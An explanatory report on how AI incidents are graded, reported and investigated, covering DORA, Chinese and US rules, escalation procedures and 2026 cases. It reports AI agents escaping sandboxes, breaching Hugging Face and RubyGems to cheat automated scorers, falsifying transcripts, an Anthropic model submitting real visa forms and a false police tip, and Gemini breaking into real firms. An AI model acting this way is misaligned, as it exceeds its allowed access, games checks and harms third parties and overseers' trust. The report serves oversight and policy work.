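A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss is major without meeting a second threshold, because the firm may not learn what the intruder took until much later. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face had hit a bank, it would be unclear whether it counted as "malicious", since the agents were looking for test answers. But the incident would probably have been major anyway if it had affected critical services, because it lasted longer than a day and the press covered it.

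DORA's two limits on affected clients, 10% of those using the service or 100,000 in total, let one rule cover both large and small firms. A bank with 5,000 clients on a service passes the threshold when an incident affects 501 of them. A bank with 20 million would need more than two million under the percentage alone, so the fixed limit applies first. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if two or more occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. Potential harm has a separate category, the "significant cyber threat", which must be both serious and highly likely to materialise. Many respondents to the consultation on the draft rules called the classification too complex.

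China uses four grades for cybersecurity incidents, and an incident reaches a grade by passing any one of several limits. The table gives the main limits, as listed in Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

| Grade | Critical infrastructure fully disrupted | Its main functions disrupted | People whose data is lost | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
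| Particularly major | 6 hours | 24 hours | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| Major | 1 hour | 3 hours | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) |
| Relatively major | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan ($700,000) |
| Ordinary | Less | Less | Fewer | Less |

Losing what Chinese law calls "important data" makes an incident at least relatively major, and losing "core data" makes it at least major. According to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident is also relatively major if it interrupts services such as water, transport or medical care for more than 100,000 people, or for over 30% of a prefecture-level region's population.

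Ordinary incidents need no report under these rules. For the three higher grades, operators of critical information infrastructure must report within one hour and most other companies within four. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the rules, gives bodies under the central government two hours. When an infrastructure operator reports a major or particularly major incident, the department that receives the report must inform the national level within 30 minutes. The grade therefore determines whether a company must report and how fast the authorities pass the report up, but the company's own deadline depends on what kind of organisation it is. The company must also work out the grade within that deadline, when it may know very little about the damage.

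### A five-level scale for AI

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades incidents from the AI Incident Database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. Ten categories come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. A language model assigns the grades from written reports, and MIT says that its grades match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' grades match each other.

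Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using a closely related version of the scale. Its level 3, "substantial", means 1 to 99 casualties, a direct loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. Level 4, "severe", covers greater harm, up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. A plane crash that kills 200 people and an epidemic that kills 900,000 would therefore have the same grade. Level 5 begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The gap appeared when people who tested the survey found the original $10 billion threshold for a catastrophe too low.

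The same level may also represent different degrees of severity in different categories. Level 5 includes both a permanent authoritarian takeover and a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues suggest that the takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. This matters mainly when an official has to compare incidents across categories, such as one at level 4 for privacy and another at level 4 for physical harm.

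The levels are also ranks, and the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 4 to 5, so averaging them makes little sense. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) instead applies statistics suited to ranks to the tracker's June 2026 data, which covered 1,498 incidents in the original ten categories. One measure shows how far a category's incidents lean towards the higher levels, and for direct harm it put malicious content first and environmental harm last. Another shows how unevenly incidents are distributed across the levels, and it reversed those two positions because nearly all environmental ratings are at the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value on this second measure does not mean more severe harm. Officials who want to rank harms by such an index therefore need to know what it measures.

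Their data also give reason to doubt the grading. The automated grader put 1,166 incidents at level 1 for direct financial harm and ten at level 5. If level 5 means losses of around $100 billion, ten is implausibly many, and the grader may have counted alleged or feared losses as real ones.

### An eight-step procedure

A scale needs a procedure around it that leads from the facts of an incident to a decision. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed one for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI law and from fields such as health and finance, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order:

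1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how certain is that? If it was not, the procedure ends.
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many exclude military use? If so, the procedure ends.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, with or without confirmed harm.
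4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats the whole cluster as one incident.
5. Which category of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If serious harm was narrowly avoided, did the incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries?

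There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally. An incident reaches this outcome through step 3, or by reaching level 4 at step 5 and spreading across borders at step 6. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer support. It is for less severe incidents that have cross-border relevance or reveal a wider risk, such as a near miss. "Discard" means no international response is necessary, though a national one may be.

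Step 3 is based on the WHO's list, and step 4 on DORA's rule on recurring incidents. Grading of the Hugging Face breach would arguably have stopped at step 3 because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, regardless of the modest damage that kept the breach below California's reporting threshold.

### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues then applied the procedure to ten incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

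| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation (step 3) |
| Users make sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Cluster, then severity (steps 4 and 5) |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss (step 8) |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Cluster, then severity (steps 4 and 5) |
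| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion (step 2) |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
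| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI | Escalate | Cluster, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Cluster, spread and irreversibility |

The paper concludes that the procedure is reliable for sudden, severe events in which AI's role is clear. Even there, some results are debatable. Espionage by people who use a model does not clearly meet any of the three conditions in step 3. In the ricin case, the outcome is "discard" while AI involvement is unconfirmed, but it would change to immediate escalation if investigators found that a model had helped with the poison. They might need weeks to find out, and in the meantime other governments would hear nothing through this procedure.

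Ten cases cannot show how often the procedure would miss a serious incident or raise a false alarm. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and wrote the criteria, and no independent panel had decided beforehand what the right outcomes were. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently and propose exercises with outside participants. The failures in the test are better evidence than the successes, because one case is enough to expose a gap in a criterion.

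### When small harms add up

The deepfake case shows such a gap. Thousands of Grok users, acting without coordination, created sexualised images of people who had not consented, including children. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour, according to the research group AI Forensics, cited by Gomez and colleagues. At that rate, users would make a million images in a little over six days.

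Gomez and colleagues rate the harm from a single image at level 2 or 3, and the harm from all the images together at level 4 or 5. Only the combined harm is enough to escalate, so an assessor who took the images one at a time would never escalate, however many there were. At step 4, the assessor can group the images because they all came from the same feature of the same product.

But the paper also reports that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. The images scored level 3 in several categories, and the procedure has no way to combine those scores. The case of psychological harm from chatbots had the same problem. Under the published severity rule, both cases should have produced only an alert. An assessor might still have escalated the deepfakes as irreversible, since nobody can recall images once they circulate, but the paper attributes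 the escalation to the severity step. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the authors' judgment that the harm was severe, which regulators' reactions supported, and not on the scale.

Part of the problem is that the scale had no suitable descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. MIT's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation may help. But the tracker rates incidents one by one and, as MIT acknowledges, does not capture harm that builds up over many events. Another remedy would be a rule like DORA's, under which several moderate scores together make an incident major. Whoever designs such a rule would have to avoid counting one injury three times, as privacy loss, psychological harm and a violation of rights.

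Gomez and colleagues also want severity grades to reflect who is harmed. A sexual deepfake of a child is legally different from one of an adult, and a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but existing severity scales include neither factor.

### Four ways to miss an incident

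Gomez and colleagues use the test to identify four patterns in current rules that let incidents go unnoticed. The most familiar is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon, or discover that its weights have leaked, without learning whether harm followed. The harm happens outside the developer's systems, and whoever sees it may not know that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues argue that pre-harm triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect.

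Severity rules also tend to judge each incident alone. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up. Such a rule would need to define which incidents belong together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* leaves open whether a repeated failure, or one model's harm to many people, counts as one incident or many. Grouping incidents by "same root cause" could combine all false statements by chatbots into one incident if the term is defined too broadly, or leave every deepfake as a separate incident if it is defined too narrowly. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual causes and give them different time windows. Grouping is harder still when incidents involve several companies. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some influence campaigns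 left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them.

Some thresholds are impossible to test in practice. Before a developer can report a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, it has to list those duties, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of smaller harms. Gomez and colleagues cite a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet reaches neither threshold. They prefer DORA's thresholds, which are measurable and much lower.

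The last pattern is treating a continuing condition as an event. Psychological harm from chatbots has no start or end date. If the procedure counts it as an incident, the criteria for international spread are always met and the alert is permanent, but if it is not counted, the harm goes unrecorded.

### Watching for a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for such conditions. A company measures a harm continuously and reports when it passes an agreed limit, rather than waiting for an incident. Financial firms already do this with fraud. Some fraud happens every day, and a bank escalates when losses exceed the level it has defined as tolerable. For AI, they would make three things reportable: a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, and the crossing of a fixed threshold for a particular harm.

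OpenAI has supplied the kind of number this would need. According to the paper, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the share rose to 0.09% after a model update and the number of users stayed the same, more than 140,000 additional people would show these risk factors in a week. A monitor would detect the change even though no single conversation would reveal it, and the date of the update would give investigators a place to start.

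The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because among hundreds of millions of people, many would have these symptoms without ever using a chatbot. This is one reason to watch for changes in the figure, although it can also change for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a new group of users or a more sensitive detector.

Companies first need shared definitions. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with those signs but is not the same. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Companies then need to replace occasional studies like these with continuous measurement before anybody can set a sensible limit.

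A tolerance is a decision about how much harm to accept, so it matters who sets it. Developers hold nearly all the data, and if they choose their own baselines, a product that has always been harmful will look normal as long as it gets no worse. A fixed ceiling on harm would catch that product, but a regulator can set one only with data from several companies, and few governments are ready to collect it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also recommends sustained monitoring for harms that accumulate.

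## Reports, investigations and shared lessons

Officials can grade an incident only after someone notices and reports it, which can take months. In 2026, Anthropic gave a model it was testing a practice copy of a US visa form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October. Officials had processed none of the applications, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems.

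The applications did no lasting damage, but they show that before anybody learns from an incident, someone has to detect it, the company has to report it, an investigator has to find the cause, and other developers have to hear about it.

### Detection

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes how large developers monitor their systems in layers. Fast automated filters check what users type and what the model answers, and anything they flag goes to slower, more thorough classifiers. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast filters missed. People then have to review the resulting alerts, separate real incidents from false alarms, and decide how urgent each incident is. A more sensitive filter catches more incidents but also produces more false alarms for them to review.

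The monitors still miss a lot. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, studied incidents at generative AI cloud services and found that people had reported 38.3% of them. That figure covers only incidents that somebody eventually caught, and it comes from commercial services, whose customers are likely to complain when something breaks. An internal test has no customers, so a failure that gets past the monitors there may go unnoticed for much longer, as the visa applications did.

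An alert is also useless unless it reaches someone who understands it. At OpenAI, the warning signs from May never reached the people who restarted its tests in July.

The evidence about an incident is sometimes split among several companies. An agent may use one company's model, run on a second company's cloud and cause harm on a third company's servers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must therefore look beyond their own logs. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, they must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users, downstream developers and other outsiders a clear way to report problems.

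### Deadlines

Once a company knows about a reportable incident, it has between one and 15 days to report it, depending on the law and the harm.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for anything else | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
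| EU Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | An update every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An amended report, if the developer chooses |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An amended report, if the developer chooses |
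| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | |

The Code's deadlines specify what the AI Act's "without undue delay" means for general-purpose models. In California and New York, the developer sends 24-hour reports to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, because it may still be able to prevent an injury. These reports don't have to go to the office that handles ordinary ones.

All of these periods start only when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so they don't address slow detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed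 before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened the delay by a few days at most, and a law would have to require better monitoring to prevent the rest.

Short deadlines also have a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that some deadlines assume a company has already found the root cause. Companies then either submit unreliable reports or face an unrealistic burden. The members have an interest here because they would have to file the reports, but the point is fair. OpenAI published its technical report more than a month after linking its agents to Hugging Face. The Code addresses the problem by asking for a first report quickly and the full analysis later, while California and New York ask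 for very little in the first place.

### What a report contains

Under SB 53, a report has four parts: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's form, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), has the same four parts.

The Code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory has to describe the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the corrective actions. It must also include a root-cause analysis, tracing the harm back to the conditions that made it possible. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years.

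The Hugging Face breach shows how much these two kinds of report differ. If the breach had been reportable in California, OpenAI could have met the requirement with a few sentences saying that agents in an internal test had entered another company's servers between 11 and 13 July. An official who read them would have learned that the incident was serious, but not how to prevent another. A root-cause analysis would have had to explain how and why agents in separate sandboxes communicated, which would have pointed to problems a developer can fix. The agents communicated through a shared service for installing software packages, which was never designed to keep its users apart. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for a way to cheat.

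A company can fill in the short form within a day, before it understands what went wrong, and Arnold and Llerena's argument for broad triggers depends on reports taking so little effort. But California and New York never require a second, fuller report. A developer that later learns more "may" amend the first one but doesn't have to. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out laws like SB 53, describes California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It concludes that the state still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

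### Who may read it

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services, or the state's attorney general, may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. New York's office may weigh those risks before sharing a report but doesn't have to, and it must consider sending the report to the attorney general.

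There are good reasons to keep incident reports secret. A report on an unrepaired weakness could show attackers how to exploit it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need that information, but it would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. A company that expects its report to become evidence has a reason to write as little as possible, so some proposals would protect companies that report.

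The public instead gets an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. California's first is due from January 2027 and New York's a year later. New York's summary will also recommend changes to the law. The usefulness of these summaries is doubtful, because few companies train models large enough to fall under the laws. If an office receives three reports in a year and newspapers have already covered two, readers will easily guess which companies were involved in those two. To keep the companies anonymous, the office may have to leave out technical details that other developers could use.

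### The federal channel in the United States

The federal government had no comparable reporting law when Anthropic came forward about the visa applications, so it improvised a requirement. On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. Curi and colleagues describe this as a break with an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name", but note that the statement left unclear what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

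The demand also had no fixed deadline, no form and no definition of an incident. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers but cites no statute. Within a week or so, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer.

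The next day, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published a more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" (SI) is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

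The visa applications fit this definition well. The model left its assigned task and used a form that is open to everyone. This involved no hacking, either of the model or of the State Department, so a rule about cybersecurity breaches would miss such a case. A rule that applies only after serious harm would miss it too. The Hugging Face breach and the earlier escapes also fit the definition.

"Uninstructed" also excludes actions directed by an adversary. Suppose an agent reads a web page on which a criminal has hidden a command, obeys it and transfers money to the criminal's account. The document treats the transfer as instructed, so it would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction helps investigators because a hijacked agent needs a different remedy from one that oversteps on its own. But a company often can't tell the two apart on the first day. The process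 Michael is designing should handle both, because the task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards.

The ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several apply directly to the 2026 cases. One is to limit agents' network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible. If the State Department's website had not been on Anthropic's list, the visa applications would have failed. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, which OpenAI failed to do before it restarted its tests in July. The last three practices are for companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

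All ten are voluntary. Within a week, Washington had declared reporting compulsory but published its only detailed guidance as non-binding advice. Anthropic reported its own incidents before either the declaration or the guidance existed.

### Who investigates

The company involved is nearly always the first to investigate an incident. It has the logs and the engineers, but also the most to lose from unflattering findings. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reconstructed its agents' actions itself and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

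It also let in outside researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had called for this kind of inquiry about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It urged companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted these inquiries to examine the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced them.

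Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the unedited reasoning of a single agent. The original plan was for one two-day visit, but when the researchers reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

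Their findings changed the explanation for the attack. Most of the agents already had their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer rather than to steal more.

The researchers also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all those they saw were small-scale. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents were targeting the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This weakens the case that the breach fell under California's deception category, though a lawyer could argue that a scorer is one of the developer's controls.

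OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven specific questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how well the company's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The researchers also could not run the internal model behind roughly 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. This meant they could not establish causes in the usual way, by changing one detail of the test and seeing whether the model behaved differently.

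OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing more that mattered to the conclusions. More unusually, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

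One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that an inquiry cannot be called independent if its subject controls access and edits. Others objected that the researchers had relied on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. There is some evidence for this second concern, because an AI agent that summarised one transcript failed to make clear that the behaviour in it was malicious and deceptive, though the researchers found no sign that it had done so on purpose. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they had little choice but to delegate much of the reading.

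The inquiry still produced facts that OpenAI had not published, some of them embarrassing. But the researchers could not compel OpenAI to give them access. If it had refused the second and third visits, they would have had to publish with the data they had, or not at all.

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports that developers send and lets it pass them on. The law's reporting provisions do not let the office demand logs, question engineers or appoint an outside investigator. The EU has stronger powers to request information, but its reporting rules do not require an independent investigation, as the research organisation GovAI notes.

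GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, proposes seven changes to the rules in the EU and the American states:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute agents;
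5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports through trial safe harbours;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

The first two concern reporting triggers and the sixth concerns penalties. The others address failures that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Attribution is the ability to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face had no way to do this in July, so it could not ask OpenAI to stop the attack.

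Rules on preserving data would help keep developers from losing evidence by accident. OpenAI's repair in early July erased the agents' first message board, though the engineers had no reason to think they were destroying evidence. A rule requiring developers to copy an affected system before repairing it would have saved the board. NIST, NSA and CISA list collecting and retaining evidence among their practices, and Hoefer reports that the guidance includes keeping logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs are essential for agents that try to edit their own transcripts.

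Preserving logs also creates privacy risks, because logs from public products contain users' private conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that these risks remain even when companies replace names with codes. A rule that covers only internal tests, or only the systems involved in an incident, would reduce them.

The third proposal leaves open who would investigate. The Washington research centre CSET has proposed an independent agency that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements, much as transport accident boards do. It would not need a company's invitation to investigate. But it would need people who can read thousands of agent transcripts, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate. It would probably also have to use AI for much of the reading, preferably models from a developer not involved in the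 incident.

### Passing on the lessons

A finding prevents further incidents only if other developers hear about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its evaluation process after the visa applications and the false police tip. Another company may well run similar tests with access to the live internet.

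The leading American developers have a private channel for such warnings. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy and hacking. The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, a restriction meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

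The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples that outsiders could check. Neither Hugging Face nor the Chinese developers are part of the pilot. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

The Forum also wants near misses to stay mainly in voluntary channels like its own, whereas GovAI wants companies to report them by law. The Forum fears that companies would share less with one another if doing so could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That is plausible, but lawmakers could prevent it by stating that a warning to another developer does not in itself create such a duty. The events of 2026 also count against relying on voluntary exchange alone. The agreement was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents began to escape. Publicity about the Hugging Face breach seems to have prompted other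 developers to look for similar incidents of their own. They identified incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed only after the breach became public, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

Governments have few ways to warn one another. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in a non-EU country where necessary, if an agreement with that country guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an agreement, the AI Office could not use this provision to send OpenAI's confidential report to regulators in Washington, even though OpenAI is an American company.

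In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the agreement sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert about a Google model would therefore have to come from someone else.

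### When no developer is watching

Everything described so far depends on the developer being able to see what its model is doing, which isn't possible when other people run an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer receives no logs and often doesn't know who the users are. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. If a criminal released a worm like this, the model's developer might first learn of it from the news.

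Matias and Zhang argue that reporting duties should extend along the whole supply chain. Besides the developer, this could include the company that builds an agent on top of the model, the cloud provider that runs it and the business that uses it. Each sees something the developer does not. The cloud provider might notice a burst of attacks from one customer's machines, and the business might notice that an agent has made payments nobody approved.

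A duty on everyone who runs an AI agent tool to report incidents would be hard to enforce and could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of these tools by early 2026. Many of those who run them are small firms or individuals who have never heard of an incident report. Cloud providers are a more practical place to start, because there are fewer of them and they already watch their networks for abuse, although they would miss a model that someone runs at home.

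Members of the public can also report incidents, but under the laws in California and New York, state offices "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, so an understaffed office can leave the public's reports unread. CSET recommends a reporting system that is easily accessible to everyone. The AI Incident Database already accepts submissions from anyone, but it has no power to act on them.

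Whistleblowers are useful when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, as some OpenAI employees said their executives wanted to do over the hijacked German wiki. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and the attorney general can pass their reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The EU's confidential tool serves the same purpose. Neither helps much when strangers are running an open-weight model, because the developer's employees haven't seen the incident.

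The American forms do not suit victims well. Suppose the administrator of a hospital network finds that an unknown agent has been copying patient files. If she reports this to California, the state must ask her for the same four things it asks developers for. She can give the date and describe what she saw, but she is unlikely to know whether a developer was using the model internally or why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the agent ran on a small open-weight model, the event doesn't qualify, because SB 53 covers only incidents that involve frontier models.

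## Arguments for and against mandatory reporting

Governments learned of the AI incidents of 2026 mainly from victims, journalists, outside researchers and companies that chose to disclose them. Supporters of mandatory reporting think this makes disclosure depend too much on chance and on companies' willingness to report. Critics think the burdens of a legal duty would outweigh its benefits, or that lawmakers should at least keep it narrow. The two sides are closer than they seem, since few critics reject every duty and hardly anyone wants companies to report everything.

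### What companies know

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that developers can see things about their models that outsiders can't, governments need some of that information to protect people, and companies won't reliably share it unless the law requires them to. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a "major knowledge gap" between companies and governments, and argues that mandatory reporting helps to close it because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events.

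Critics dispute the third premise. A company can have good reasons to disclose an incident voluntarily, such as keeping its customers' trust or publishing its own account before a journalist does. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face breach and gave outside researchers access, though no American law required either. If companies generally did this, a legal duty would add little except paperwork, but two other incidents, both from May 2026, suggest that they don't.

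### RubyGems and Gemini

In May, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. On 12 May, RubyGems' security team announced a "major malicious attack". The registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

Four months later, three outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes their clues. Many packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the packages retrieved files with the same tricks as the agents that had taken over dormant wikis. The researchers also reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had used the registry to reach the internet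 for "harmless tasks". It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report with the EU's AI Office either. Willison sees two possible reasons why OpenAI did not contact RubyGems. Either it still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and decided not to get in touch. A legal duty to report, backed by penalties, might have changed that decision, but it would have achieved nothing if OpenAI didn't know about the attack, unless there was also a duty to monitor.

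The RubyGems case is also awkward for supporters of mandatory reporting. The EU's reporting duty already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet enforce it, and neither goodwill nor this vague duty led to a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

Google more clearly decided not to publish its case. Its model Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Gemini's target was a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the test environment had internet access that Irregular had not intended. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

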